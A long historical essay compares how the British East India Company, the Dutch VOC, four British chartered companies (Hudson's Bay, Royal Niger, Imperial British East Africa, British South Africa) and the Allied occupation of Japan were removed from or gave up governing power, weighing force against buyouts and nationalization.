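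By then the local European force had few defenders in London. A majority of the royal commission had favoured abolishing it because they thought it caused professional jealousy and was less disciplined than the royal regiments. Parliament ended it as a separate force in 1860, and the next year the remaining men could volunteer for the British Army. The company's artillery joined the Royal Artillery, and its European infantry became numbered regiments of foot.

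The men objected to the terms of their employment, and few seem to have wanted the directors back. Even with the law and far more troops on its side, the government lost about 10,000 trained soldiers because it had not offered them a choice at the start.

The same commission also tried to keep Britain from again depending so heavily on the sepoys' obedience. It recommended a permanent force of 80,000 Europeans in India, with no more than two Indian soldiers to each European in Bengal and three in Madras and Bombay. Europeans would also man most of the artillery.

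### The emperor's grant

The company drew its powers from the Mughal emperor as well as from Parliament. In 1765 the emperor, Shah Alam II, granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, and it promised him a yearly tribute in return. At least formally, this made the company his agent as well as Parliament's. But it had demanded the grant after defeating him and his allies in battle the year before, and in 1786 Warren Hastings told the House of Commons that the British title to Bengal came "from the sword alone".

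The emperor could not make the company keep its side of the bargain. It stopped paying the tribute in the early 1770s, after he moved to Delhi under the protection of the Marathas, a rival Indian power. Company troops captured Delhi in 1803, after which the emperor lived on a company pension.

His grandson, Bahadur Shah II, acquired an army in May 1857, when the mutineers from Meerut reached Delhi and declared their support for him. By mid-August, according to a British spy, the rebel force there had nearly 18,000 men and 33 guns. David thinks the soldiers held the real power. They persuaded the emperor to write to Indian princes for help, and when a landowner asked him for troops, their officers refused to send any until they had driven the British from the ridge outside the city.

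The British retook Delhi in September 1857, and early in 1858 a military commission tried Bahadur Shah in his own palace. The charges described him as a pensioner and subject of the British government who had encouraged mutiny and rebellion. The commission convicted him, and the government exiled him to Burma, where he died in 1862.

The historian F. W. Buckler argued in *The Political Theory of the Indian Mutiny* (1922) that the company, not its soldiers, was the rebel in 1857. In his view the company had governed Bengal as the Mughal emperor's officer, and no emperor had ever released it from that position, so the soldiers who marched to Delhi were returning to their lawful sovereign. Douglas Dewar and H. L. Garrett replied in 1924 that the emperors had lost any real sovereignty long before, and that the homage British officials kept paying them was only a formality.

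Buckler's case is stronger on the law than on the soldiers' motives. Parliament had asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the company's territories in 1813 without asking the emperor to agree. But many of the rebels gathered around other rulers. At Cawnpore they offered Nana Sahib, the adopted son of a deposed Maratha ruler, a kingdom if he joined them and death if he sided with the British. An adviser then persuaded him to stay away from Delhi, where he would have lost his influence. Even if Buckler is right that the emperors kept the legal right to dismiss the company, for ninety-two years they had no soldiers who would enforce it.

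## The nationalization of the Dutch East India Company

On 24 December 1795 the Dutch government decreed that the directors of its East India Company (VOC, from its Dutch initials) would lose their posts, and on 1 March 1796 a state committee replaced them. The change took ten weeks, compared with the eighty-five years Parliament needed to take India from the British company. The VOC had by then depended on public money for more than ten years. The government had come to power earlier in 1795 with the support of a French army. It now claimed ports and provinces from South Africa to the Moluccas, but Britain was already taking many of them.

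### A charter with an end date

The States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, created the Dutch East India Company (VOC) in 1602 by merging several smaller companies, partly to weaken Spain and Portugal. According to Reynders and Gerritsen's *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (2009), the company could make contracts with princes and rulers in the name of the States General, build forts, appoint governors, keep armed forces and install judges. It also had a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope.

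Historians, including Vink in *The East Indies*, usually add the right to wage war to the company's chartered powers. *The Rise of the Company-State*, a commentary on the charter, calls this power explicit. No clause in the translated charter explicitly grants it, although a company with forts, soldiers and European enemies could hardly have operated without it. The VOC took much of the spice trade by force, and Koot notes in *The VOC, the Dutch East India Company, 1602-1799* that the States General rarely interfered.

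On paper, the States General kept some control. The company's governors, judges and soldiers had to swear loyalty to both the States General and the company, and the States General had the right to approve the appointment of governors. When the directors could not agree on an important matter, they had to refer it to the States General. But the state could not use the company's ships, cannon or ammunition without the company's consent.

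The charter ran for twenty-one years, and the States General renewed it every time it came due. The Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie* describes these renewals as rounds of bargaining. Cities and provinces demanded seats on the company's boards in return for their support, and in wartime the States General sometimes asked for money or naval help. Haarlem and Leiden each obtained a directorship this way in the 1640s. Nobody raised the company's conduct in Asia during these negotiations until late in the eighteenth century. The charter's sunset clause did not make the company easy to remove, because for most of two centuries the people who could have let the charter lapse preferred a share of the company.

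### Dividends, war and debt

Koot, who relies on the economic historians Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude, finds that the VOC paid out more in dividends between 1690 and 1760 than it earned in profit. After 1730 it could do so only by running down its capital in Asia. It then had to borrow in Amsterdam against the cargoes it expected home to fit out its next fleet, and by 1760 these short-term debts exceeded the expected earnings. The directors could not see the problem clearly because the company's bookkeeping hid what each part of the business cost.

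Ruling territory worsened the VOC's finances because military and administrative costs in Asia grew faster than taxes. Between 1740 and 1780, the company had to send 28 guilders from Europe for every 100 guilders of revenue in Asia. The British East India Company was coming to rely on taxes from Bengal in the same years, but the VOC still depended on selling Asian goods in the Netherlands and had little else to support it if the ships stopped coming.

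They stopped in 1780, when the Fourth Anglo-Dutch War began. No fleets came home, the company could hold no auctions of any importance, and according to the Nationaal Archief it lost its credit at one blow. The war, which lasted until 1784, halved the number of its ships. Koot puts the direct cost at 43 million guilders. The company had still had net capital of 62 million guilders in 1780, mostly in ships, goods and equipment, and by 1784 this had fallen to zero. (The direct cost does not account for the whole fall, so lost sales probably explain much of the rest.)

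Vink gives the company's spending and sales by decade. Spending here means the cost of building and fitting out ships, plus the money and goods the company sent to Asia.

| Period | Spending (million guilders) | Sales (million guilders) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1770 | 198.9 | 213.6 | +14.7 |
| 1770–1780 | 186.5 | 199.6 | +13.1 |
| 1780–1790 | 212.3 | 145.9 | −66.4 |
| 1790–1795 | 86.7 | 61.2 | −25.5 |

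Sales had exceeded spending in every decade since 1640, though in the 1750s by only 3 million guilders. After 1780 they never did again.

The company asked the state for help, arguing that it still had ships and goods in Batavia, its Asian headquarters on Java. The States General supplied 58 million guilders between 1784 and 1790 and, by Koot's account, about the same amount again afterwards.

Published totals for the company's final debt range from 110 million to 120 million guilders, but they refer to different dates. Koot puts the debt at 120 million when the state nationalized the company and added the debt to its own. *VOC (Dutch India Company)*, a page on a commercial website, gives 110 million at the dissolution at the end of 1799 but no breakdown, so Koot's figure is more trustworthy. Koot's figure is also close to the roughly 116 million guilders of public support. If most of that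 support was loans or guarantees, the state was largely taking over debts it was already owed or had guaranteed.

The VOC's end is more accurately described as insolvency followed by nationalization than as bankruptcy, the term many accounts use. *The Dutch East Indies Company* (Crump, 2006), for example, states that the company was "declared bankrupt in 1799". The VOC certainly could not pay what it owed, but bankruptcy is a legal procedure in which a court or the creditors take charge of a debtor's property and divide it. Instead, the state took over the VOC's management, and later its possessions and debts, so its creditors ended up with a claim on the Dutch Republic.

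### The directors lose their protectors

The VOC was insolvent, and for eleven years after the war only public money from the States General kept it going. The politicians asked for little in return. In 1786 the States of Holland, the government of the richest province, had six more directors added to the Amsterdam board to look after Asian affairs. It wanted new directors in Zeeland too, but Zeeland refused.

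A lender in that position could have demanded much more. It didn't, partly because the borrowers and the lenders were largely the same people. In 1780 all but six of the company's 67 directors were regents, members of the families that ran the Dutch cities, and they used their seats to hand out jobs and contracts. The company was also by far the largest employer in the country. Letting it fail would have hurt thousands of workers, as well as the regents and anyone who had lent it money.

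The States General did start to ask about the charter, which was due to end in 1796, but the discussion moved slowly. Colenbrander's *Inventaris van de archieven van het Comité*, a guide to the papers of the state committee that later replaced the directors, records the delays. The States General raised the extension in October 1793. In January 1794 the directors put the question to the commissioners-general, officials with special powers whom they had sent to Asia to reform the company. The commissioners' answer is dated 4 July 1795, after the old Republic had ceased to exist.

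French troops overran the country in January 1795, and Dutch revolutionaries set up the Batavian Republic in alliance with France. William V of Orange, who was both stadtholder (the hereditary chief officer of the provinces) and director-general of the VOC, fled to England. The new rulers had no obligations to the regents. On 15 September 1795 Holland's revolutionary assembly decreed a change in the company's management. A week later its counterpart in Zeeland asked the directors for their views, which the directors printed as *Bericht der Vergadering van Zeventien* (listed in Bibliotheek.nl's catalogue). The States General settled the matter for the whole country in December.

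The committee that took over on 1 March 1796 had 21 members according to the Nationaal Archief and 28 according to Colenbrander, who counts 17 from Holland and 6 from Zeeland. It had departments for defence, for government in Asia and at the Cape, for trade and shipping, and for finance. It was wholly subordinate to the National Assembly, the new republic's parliament. At home it dismissed many employees and moved the work of the company's six regional offices to Amsterdam. It had no money to send out its own ships, so it hired Danish ones, which could sail under a neutral flag.

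The government dismissed the VOC's directors in 1796 but extended the charter beyond that year, so the company continued to exist legally for almost four years while the state ran the business. Vink says that the charter lapsed on 31 December 1799, and the Nationaal Archief says that it was revoked the following day. The difference matters little because the directors had already lost their power, and Van Rinsum dates the end of the VOC to 1796. When the charter ended, the state also took over the company's possessions, and in May 1800 it abolished the committee. In November 1802, nearly seven years after dismissing the directors, the state was still deciding what should replace them, and it appointed a commission to advise on how to govern the Asian territories and trade with them.

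The shareholders seem to have done badly. Koot describes how the company's debt became part of the national debt but records no payment for the shares, and it is hard to see what the state would have been buying. The company had no net assets in 1784 and made an average annual loss after that. Limited liability capped the shareholders' losses at the value of their shares. They, or the people they had bought from, had also already received some of the company's capital as dividends that it had not earned. The British company's shareholders got a guaranteed income because their company still had commercial assets to surrender.

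Force played little part in Amsterdam. The company's soldiers were on the other side of the world and the new government had a French army behind it, so the superior-force claim holds for the dismissal of the directors, but only weakly. A company that needed state loans to send out its ships could not have resisted the state even if there had been no soldiers in the country. The French army did change the company's principal, the government it answered to. The old Republic had the same legal power over the VOC and an even longer list of unpaid debts to complain of, yet it kept the directors in office. The regents might eventually have nationalized their own company, but their record up to 1795 gives little reason to think so.

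### What the new owner could not reach

The Batavian Republic's claim to the company's possessions was disputed from the start. On 7 February 1795 William V, in exile at Kew near London, wrote what are known as the Kew Letters, ordering the officials in charge of the possessions to admit British forces. Britain had pressed him to do this under an existing treaty of alliance, supposedly to keep the French out. Officials in Asia could find equally good reasons to obey William, who was the company's director-general, or the government in The Hague, since they had sworn loyalty to the States General.

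The letters helped Britain take more than half of the Dutch territories in the East. Britain captured the Cape in September 1795 and completed its conquest of Dutch Ceylon in February 1796, so the company had lost both before the state committee began work. The committee had a department of defence but no fleet that could recover them.

Java stayed Dutch. The governor-general and his council in Batavia, together with the commissioners-general, ignored William's orders and declared for the Batavian Republic. But they blocked anyone who wanted the liberal reforms the Republic stood for, including Dirk van Hogendorp, a former company official. The committee distrusted them but could do little about it. At first, nationalization changed little for the officials in Batavia except whom they wrote to. Colenbrander lists the letters they sent home. Between March 1796 and February 1797, some still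 went to the old directors and others to the committee, and from March 1797 they all went to the committee.

Loyalty to a distant republic with almost no ships may have suited these officials better than any alternative. A British occupation would have brought a garrison and a new governor, whereas the committee could only send letters, and an exchange of letters took at least a year and a half. The committee could not have forced Batavia to recognize it, because the state had little force it could use in Java. The troops there served under the same officials it would have had to discipline.

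The company's old government in Batavia therefore remained largely in place for eight years after its last charter ended. In 1808 Herman Willem Daendels arrived as governor-general, appointed by Louis Bonaparte, whom his brother Napoleon had made king of Holland in 1806, to reorganize Java and defend it against Britain. Daendels brought no army, and the officials in Batavia accepted his commission even though they could have expelled him. This counts against a strict reading of the superior-force claim. Twelve years of instructions from the Netherlands had failed to dislodge the old government, and it took a determined person on the spot with a valid appointment to do so.

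He was less successful against Britain, which conquered Java in 1811, a few months after he left. By then the Dutch state had lost almost all the Asian possessions it took over from the VOC, but it still had the company's debts. After Napoleon's defeat, Britain kept Ceylon and the Cape and returned the Indonesian islands to a new Dutch kingdom, which ruled them directly rather than reviving the company.

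## Buying back governing rights: Rupert's Land, the Niger, East Africa and Rhodesia

Between 1869 and 1923, four British chartered companies gave up their governing powers in buyouts: the Hudson's Bay Company, the Imperial British East Africa Company, the Royal Niger Company and the British South Africa Company. They could be bought out because each still had something to sell, unlike the company the Dutch state took over, whose debts far exceeded its assets. At least part of the money in these deals paid for the right to govern, whereas the East India Company's guaranteed dividend had paid for commercial property.

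None of the four companies used its soldiers to hold out for better terms. The payments may have persuaded them not to, or they may have been too weak to consider it. If the payments persuaded them, better-armed companies should have received more than weaker ones. Otherwise, the price should have depended on other things, such as a company's accounts, its legal claims and how badly it needed the money.

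### Rupert's Land and the Red River Resistance

In 1670 Charles II made the Hudson's Bay Company the "absolute lords and proprietors" of Rupert's Land, the country whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay. Two centuries later the new Dominion of Canada wanted it because, according to Canada History Project's *Rupert's Land*, settlers were looking for farms in the Red River valley, Americans were threatening to move up the valley, and Canadian politicians planned a railway to the Pacific. In 1868 the British Parliament passed an act that allowed the company to surrender its territory to the Queen, who would then transfer it to Canada.

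The company sealed its deed of surrender on 19 November 1869. Under the terms in Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory*, Canada would pay £300,000 and the company would keep its trading posts. The company could also choose land around the posts, up to a total of 50,000 acres under the negotiated terms in The Gazette. For fifty years it could claim up to one-twentieth of any land Canada set out for settlement in the fertile belt. The belt ran from the United States border to the North Saskatchewan River and from the Rocky Mountains to Lake Winnipeg. Canada promised not to put any exceptional tax on the company's land, trade or employees.

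The land was probably the larger part of the price. Canada History Project puts the company's twentieth at about 2.8 million hectares (nearly 7 million acres). The cash came to $1.46 million, according to the historical essay *How much did Canada 'pay' First Nations for the prairies?* At a dollar an acre, the land would have been worth more than four times the cash. But it would be worth little unless settlers came, so the company had good reason to want Canadian rule to succeed.

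Nobody had consulted the people who lived there. Most of the roughly 12,000 inhabitants of the Red River settlement were Métis, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, and they feared for their land and their say in government. In the autumn of 1869 they formed a committee under Louis Riel and turned back William McDougall, the governor Canada had sent. On 2 November they occupied Fort Garry, the company's headquarters in the settlement, without a fight. The company had already lost control of Red River when it signed away its government in London seventeen days later.

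The Canadian government then refused to complete the purchase until it could have the territory peacefully. The company could no longer govern the settlement, and Canada had no legal right to. John A. Macdonald, the Canadian prime minister, warned McDougall not to proclaim Canadian authority early, because this would end the company's rule and entitle the inhabitants to form a government out of necessity. McDougall issued a proclamation before the warning reached him. Riel's provisional government ran the settlement through the winter and sent delegates to negotiate in Ottawa. In March 1870 it executed Thomas Scott, a prisoner from Ontario, which caused an outcry there and increased the pressure for a military expedition.

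Canada responded by making concessions and sending troops. The Manitoba Act, passed in May 1870, made the settlement and some surrounding land a province with its own legislature. It protected the French language and church schools, and set aside 1.4 million acres for the children of Métis families. But the federal government kept control of public land, and in 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Crown had failed to carry out the land grant diligently. According to the Manitoba Museum, the deed of surrender and the Act both took effect on 15 July 1870. Colonel Garnet Wolseley had set out in May with British regulars and Canadian militia. Riel and his followers fled when Wolseley arrived in August, according to *The Arctic 1870*, from the historical atlas Omniatlas.

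The company had little to do with the Act that set the terms on which Red River joined Canada, or with Wolseley's expedition, which decided who would hold Fort Garry. The company had no garrison that could stop Riel, and he wanted terms from Canada, by then the only government with anything to offer him.

### The Niger: a profitable company in the way of the French

The Royal Niger Company, chartered in 1886, governed and traded along the lower Niger under its founder, Sir George Goldie. It had paid shareholders 6 per cent every year since the charter on a paid-up capital of £500,000, and according to Hansard it had also built up a considerable reserve.

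There are two explanations for why the Royal Niger Company lost its charter. Africa Is Country's *Who sold Nigeria to the British for £865k in 1899?* (2014) traces the loss to a revolt by the people of Brass, a trading state in the Niger delta, whom the company had shut out of their old markets. In January 1895, led by their king, Koko, they attacked the company's port at Akassa. Britain fined Brass £500, and when Koko refused its terms, it declared him an outlaw and offered a £200 reward for him. He killed himself in exile in 1898. By this account, the government revoked the charter because the affair had turned British opinion against the company.

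The revolt damaged the company's reputation, but the government took more than four years to act on it. French expansion fits the dates better. In the late 1890s French troops were occupying places that the company claimed by treaty, and its constabulary of several hundred African soldiers under British officers could not keep them out. The British government raised a larger force of its own, the West African Frontier Force, and settled the borders with France in treaties of June 1898 and March 1899. According to *Europe and Africa*, an older history, Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, told the Treasury on 15 June 1899 that he wished to relieve the company of its political powers, and by 30 June the government had an agreement with Goldie.

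The agreement allowed payments of up to £865,000. One critic in the Commons said the terms gave the company its entire capital plus a £100,000 bonus, and that the government would also take over some of its liabilities. He said the £10 shares had risen from £10 in 1897 to between £19 and £21 in 1899. According to Hansard, he could find no explanation for the rise except the negotiations, and added that a member of the government held shares. Another member complained that he could not tell from the published papers what the money was for, and said a select committee should have taken evidence.

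Part of the Niger Company's claim rested on money it had lost by governing. Hansard records a critic calling this a "bogus deficit", because the company had declared it while paying large dividends and adding to its reserve. He was right that a company with both a government and a business can choose, within limits, which of them appears to lose money. He also warned that if Parliament paid this deficit, it could hardly refuse the British South Africa Company, and that this would eventually cost the country £10 million.

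British taxpayers paid for the purchase. The Treasury borrowed most of the sum through terminable annuities, to be repaid yearly from money Parliament voted for foreign and colonial services. Five years later a member of Parliament asked what income the country had received from buying a company that paid dividends. According to Hansard, the chancellor of the exchequer replied that the payment was for the company's administrative powers and had bought no shares. The company kept its trade and, for ninety-nine years, a claim to half the mining royalties from a large part of northern Nigeria.

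The National Archives' *Revocation of Royal Niger Company's Charter* lists the official notice revoking the charter, dated 28 December 1899. The Crown took over on 1 January 1900, and most of the company's soldiers joined the new Nigerian regiments of the Frontier Force. They had already been fighting alongside the Force, which could offer them the same kind of work.

### East Africa: a company that could not afford to wait

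The Imperial British East Africa Company was much weaker. It had a Crown charter for the interior of what is now Kenya and leased a ten-mile-deep strip of coast from the Sultan of Zanzibar. The charter obliged it to follow the foreign secretary's directions on many matters. Its revenue from governing did not cover the costs, and by 1893 it had withdrawn from Uganda. Britain declared a protectorate over Uganda in 1894 and needed a secure route there from the coast, so ministers could not let the company collapse.

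But the government could let the company wait. In August 1894 Sir Edward Grey, the junior foreign minister, told the Commons that, as far as he could remember, the company had first asked for £300,000. He said that if the two sides could not agree, it would be necessary to consider the company's position and the duties its charter involved. Hansard's wording is polite, but the company was losing money every month, so having to carry on with those duties was a serious threat.

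The company's shareholders accepted £250,000 in March 1895. The Spectator, a London weekly, thought the government had used its legal powers with "some roughness and want of generosity", probably because it feared setting a precedent for other companies. The directors argued that they had spent much of their money at the government's request. The company had to keep running the territory until Parliament voted Britain's share, and a member asked whether ministers would at least cover the costs of this delay. In June the Commons voted £80,000 for both the grant to the company and help with administration costs, according to Hansard.

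Britain paid only £50,000 of the £250,000 price. Ministers described Britain's share as compensation for the work the company had done. Zanzibar paid the other £200,000, which Hansard for 13 June 1895 describes as the price of the coastal lease and the company's assets. Formally, the Sultan was recovering his own territory. But Zanzibar was already a British protectorate, and although it had paid most of the price, Britain governed the coastal strip as part of its new East Africa Protectorate. The Sultan remained only the strip's nominal sovereign, according to an introduction published by Microform Digital, an archive publisher.

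The company surrendered all its property except mortgages and other loans it had made. Its mostly Swahili and Sudanese soldiers at Mombasa became the core of the East Africa Rifles, which the new protectorate set up that year. Many of the company's Sudanese soldiers in Uganda had already changed employers in 1893, when a British commissioner replaced the company there.

### The raid that cost the South Africa Company its police

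The British South Africa Company was the most heavily armed of the four, and it had conquered most of what it ruled. Cecil Rhodes, a mining magnate and Cape politician, obtained its charter in October 1889. The colonial secretary favoured a charter because he thought it would give him more control than he would have if Rhodes and his partners registered an ordinary company. Ministers also inserted what they called a "novel principle", which let the Crown end the company's public powers after twenty-five years, and again at the end of every ten years after that.

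In 1890 the company sent settlers and police into Mashonaland, in present-day Zimbabwe. Three years later it raised a force against Lobengula, king of the Ndebele (or Matabele), who claimed authority over the whole country. With some help from a British police force, it fought three battles against armies of 5,000 to 8,000 men. Lobengula fled and died. The Crown could then have taken over the government, but in 1894 the colonial secretary saw serious objections to creating another colony, and the company was willing to bear the expense.

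On 29 December 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, the company's administrator, led about 500 men, most of them company police, into the Transvaal, a neighbouring Boer republic. He hoped to support a rising by British and other foreign residents in Johannesburg. The rising largely failed, Boer forces surrounded his column, and he surrendered on 2 January 1896. Rhodes, who was by then both prime minister of the Cape Colony and the company's manager in Africa, had helped to plan the raid and had to resign as prime minister.

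A company with a British charter had invaded a state with which Britain was at peace, so the government took command of the company's armed forces. It put a British officer, Sir Richard Martin, in charge of them under the high commissioner, the Crown's chief representative in South Africa. The company kept paying for them. Parliament had made a similar arrangement for royal regiments in India in 1788, but this one went further because the Crown now commanded the company's only force.

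The company was too weak to object. The raid had taken many of its police out of Rhodesia, as settlers now called the territory. The Ndebele rose against the company in March 1896 and the Shona of Mashonaland followed in June, and it needed British troops to defeat them. After 1896 the company could not have fought the Crown, yet it governed Southern Rhodesia for another twenty-seven years.

The company's rule in Rhodesia lasted so long because any government that ended it would have had to cover the company's losses. The railways, roads and telegraphs that white settlement required cost far more than the territory's taxes brought in, and shareholders paid the difference. Ministers chose to supervise the company more closely instead of removing it. An 1898 order required annual audits and created a legislative council that included some elected settlers, although only the company's administrator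 could propose taxes or spending.

### Who owned the land

The settlers used their seats on the council to question the company's finances. In 1902 some of them argued that if the company owned the land, its government should tax the company like any other landowner. The company then began to record its income from land sales in its own commercial accounts instead of the government's. This made the government's losses look larger, which would matter if someone ever had to repay them.

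The charter's first twenty-five years ended in October 1914, but earlier that year the settlers had voted down the party that wanted self-government. The Crown extended the company's rule for ten years. According to M. Elaine Lee's *An Analysis of the Rhodesian Referendum, 1922* (1977), the Crown also agreed that self-government could come sooner if an absolute majority of the legislative council asked for it. Meanwhile, the legislative council had challenged the company's claim to own the unalienated land (land not yet granted to anyone). The question went to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the highest court for British territories overseas.

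In July 1918 the Privy Council ruled on four claims to the land or an interest in it, made by the company, the elected settlers, the African inhabitants and the Crown (*In re Southern Rhodesia*, 1919). The company relied partly on a concession that King Lobengula had granted in 1891 to Eduard Lippert, a German financier, who later sold it to the company. The judges found that the concession had only allowed Lippert to allot land to others in Lobengula's name, and had given him none. The company had also occupied and disposed of the land for decades, but it had done so as the Crown's administrator. Its conquest of 1893 did not support its claim either, because a company that conquers territory under a British charter does so on behalf of the Crown.

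The land therefore belonged to the Crown, but the judges held that the company could recover the money it had properly spent on government. They compared the Crown to a landowner who cannot afford to develop his estate and employs an agent to do it. An agent who has to spend his own money can normally expect the owner to repay him unless they have agreed otherwise, and the Crown and the company had not. While the company governed, it could repay itself by selling land. If the Crown removed it, the Crown would have to repay the balance from further land sales or from public funds.

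So the Crown could still end the company's government on the dates in the charter, but it would have to reimburse the company for everything it had properly spent and not recovered. The judges regretted that nobody had settled this at the start, and thought one sentence in the 1894 agreement would have been enough. The country's value was then unknown, and neither side could have been sure whether the sentence would cost it money.

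The judges let the African claim to the land lapse although nobody had expressly taken the land away, yet they protected the company's expenses because nobody had expressly excluded repayment. Lawyers for the African inhabitants, paid by sympathizers in Britain, argued that the people had owned the land long before the company arrived and had never agreed to give it up. The judges doubted that English law could recognize any individual rights held by Lobengula's subjects, whom they placed near the bottom of a scale of "social organization". In any case, they said, such rights would have been incompatible with white settlement, which the Crown had wanted.

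### A vote on what would come next

The company lost what it had considered its main asset in the country and much of its reason to govern. Lee finds that it then refused to finance any more deficits. Settlers concluded that if they had to pay for their own administration, they might as well run it. In 1920 they gave almost all the elected seats to supporters of self-government.

In December 1920 the colonial secretary, Lord Milner, suggested putting off self-government until after the elections of 1924 and offered a development loan of £150,000 a year. With somebody else paying for development, the company now preferred to stay for a while. It hoped the settlers would come to favour joining the Union of South Africa, from which it expected better terms for its assets. But Winston Churchill replaced Milner two months later and appointed a committee under Lord Buxton, which recommended a referendum.

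On 27 October 1922, voters chose between self-government and joining South Africa. Continued company rule was not on the ballot. The company discreetly supported union. One of its directors, Dougal Malcolm, wrote that it should help the campaign "quietly through the Goldfields", a mining company, because "it would not do for us to appear in the matter". Most of the settlers' newspapers also backed union. Union lost by 5,989 votes to 8,774.

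Fewer than 19,000 people had been entitled to vote, and almost all of them were white, because property and income requirements kept out nearly everyone else. *Blowing the Whistle on the Rhodesian Dog Whistle*, from an anonymous blog by plagueonbothhouses, quotes another work's figure of 60 black voters on the register, out of a black population of almost 900,000. The exact number may be unreliable, but the scale of the exclusion is not in doubt.

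### The bill for Rhodesia

In 1919 the government appointed a commission under Lord Cave, a judge and former home secretary, to work out what the company was owed up to March 1918. The company claimed £7,866,000, which would have been about £18 million with interest. In January 1921 the commission found that the company was owed £4,435,000 without interest, according to a cable in Papers Past's *Extra Edition Late News*. That sum was still subject to deductions for land that the company had granted to itself or exchanged for something other than cash. The commission did not specify in its award who should pay.

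Ministers first planned to repay the company gradually from land sales. The company contested this, and after long negotiations both sides accepted a lump sum of £3,750,000, about 85 per cent of Cave's figure. According to Hansard for 23 July 1923, Southern Rhodesia's new government would contribute £2 million in return for the unalienated land, and Britain would pay the remaining £1,750,000. Britain also gave up any claim to the £1,953,826 it had advanced to the company for the First World War, although ministers had never decided how much of this they could have demanded back.

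In 1898 the company asked for its losses to become a public debt of the territory, but the Crown refused to commit itself. Twenty-five years later the territory paid more than half the price, though its elected settlers had at least taken part in the negotiations. Buxton congratulated them on a good bargain and, according to Hansard, told the Lords that the company's claims had "been cut to the bone".

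The company was still well off. It used more than half the cash to reduce its share capital, and kept its railway investments, large areas of land and the mineral rights of both Rhodesias, which had brought in a net £129,000 in the previous financial year, according to The Spectator. In Northern Rhodesia, where Britain took over the government in April 1924, the company was also to receive half the net revenue from unalienated land for forty years. White settlers there had protested against its land claims.

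The company's mineral rights turned out to be worth more than anything else it held. Southern Rhodesia bought the rights in its territory for £2 million in 1933. The rights in Northern Rhodesia became immensely valuable as the copper mines grew, and the company continued to collect royalties on the copper long after it had stopped governing the territory. It gave up these rights only in October 1964, on the eve of the territory's independence as Zambia, for £4 million, of which Britain and the new government each paid half. Before allowing for inflation, that was more than the company had received for giving up the government of both Rhodesias.

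### Did money replace force?

| Company | Armed strength at the end | Trigger | Price | Who paid | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson's Bay (1869–70) | No garrison able to hold Red River | Canada wanted the prairies | £300,000 and land | Canada | Trade, posts and one-twentieth of the fertile belt |
| Imperial British East Africa (1895) | A small force at Mombasa | It was running out of money, and Britain needed the route to Uganda | £250,000 | Zanzibar £200,000, Britain £50,000 | Mortgages and other claims for money lent |
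| Royal Niger (1899–1900) | A constabulary of several hundred | French expansion | Up to £865,000 | British taxpayers | Trade and half of some mining royalties |
| British South Africa (1923–24) | Police under Crown command since 1896 | The land ruling and the settlers' vote | £3.75 million, with war advances waived | Southern Rhodesia £2 million, Britain the rest | Minerals, land, railway investments and a share of Northern Rhodesian land revenue |

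The companies' armed strength does little to explain these prices. The British South Africa Company received by far the most money, but it had lost command of its police a generation earlier, and its price started from an audit of its losses. The Niger Company had more soldiers than the East Africa Company and did better, but it was also profitable and could wait, whereas the East Africa Company needed the money. The Hudson's Bay Company had virtually no army and received millions of acres.

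There is therefore little reason to think Britain paid these companies not to fight. Their officers were mostly British, their charters came from the Crown, and none could have supplied a war against it. The superior-force claim holds in all four cases, but only because there was no real contest. Britain had superior force in Rhodesia for twenty-seven years but did not use it to remove the company, because it preferred to let shareholders pay for the government.

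The buyouts weren't all cheap, though, and military superiority does not explain why Britain paid anything. Parliament could have ended any of the charters by statute without compensation. But that would have frightened investors whom ministers wanted to finance other colonies, and in Rhodesia the Crown's judges had upheld the company's claim. Paying avoided lawsuits and arguments in Parliament, and it secured an orderly handover from people who could otherwise have been slow and unhelpful. The critic who predicted in 1899 that the Niger precedent would cost £10 million was right that the South Africa Company would ask to be repaid for its losses, but British taxpayers paid much less than he feared.

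The money also went entirely to the companies. Macdonald told the Canadian Parliament in 1870 that the charter had given the Hudson's Bay Company all the land in Rupert's Land, and the deed of surrender left Canada to deal later with any "claims of Indians to compensation". Nobody asked the people of the Niger or the East African coast whether they wanted a new ruler. According to Hansard, Africans in Southern Rhodesia who lived on the unalienated land outside the reserves paid rent for it. While the government still planned to repay the company by selling this land, one member of Parliament asked whether the African occupants could at least have the first chance to buy it.

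Under the 1923 agreement on Northern Rhodesia, the company could be due a share of the money from disposing of land that the government later held in trust for Africans. A law reproduced by vLex, a legal database, directed most of this money into a special fund, but only after any share due to the company. The white voters of Southern Rhodesia and the Métis of Red River were the only people under company rule who got terms of their own, and the Métis got theirs by occupying a fort.

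## The end of the occupation of Japan

The United States could end the occupation of Japan without defeating or buying out the authority that had governed the country since 1945, because most of that authority's troops were American. The main obstacle was a disagreement in Washington between the State Department, which wanted a peace treaty, and the military, which wanted to wait. The occupation ended on 28 April 1952, but American forces stayed in Japan under a second treaty, and the United States governed Okinawa for another twenty years.

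### The Supreme Commander and the Allies

After Japan surrendered, General Douglas MacArthur took charge as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers. His orders of 6 September 1945, the State Department's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur* (1945), made the Emperor and the Japanese government subordinate to him and barred him from entertaining any Japanese question about the scope of his authority. He was to govern through the Japanese government as long as this produced satisfactory results. If it didn't, he could act directly and use force.

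In the Potsdam Declaration of July 1945, the Allies promised to withdraw their troops once Japan had a peaceful and responsible government. Under MacArthur's orders, the United States would follow this promise in good faith as its own policy, but was not bound by it as a contract. The Japanese therefore had no agreed date for the end of the occupation, and once disarmed they could not demand one by force.

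In December 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to give the other Allies a say through two committees. MacArthur received the terms in a telegram, *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC* (National Diet Library, 1945). The Far Eastern Commission, with eleven member states, would meet in Washington, set policy and review the Supreme Commander's orders. Its decisions needed a majority that included the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The Allied Council for Japan would meet in Tokyo and advise MacArthur, but he remained the "sole Executive authority" and could usually overrule it.

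These voting rules gave the United States far more power than the other members. It could send MacArthur interim directives on urgent matters that the commission had not yet settled, and the commission could not change a directive without the American vote. The United States had to wait for the commission's agreement only on fundamental changes to the constitution, the system of control or the Japanese government as a whole.

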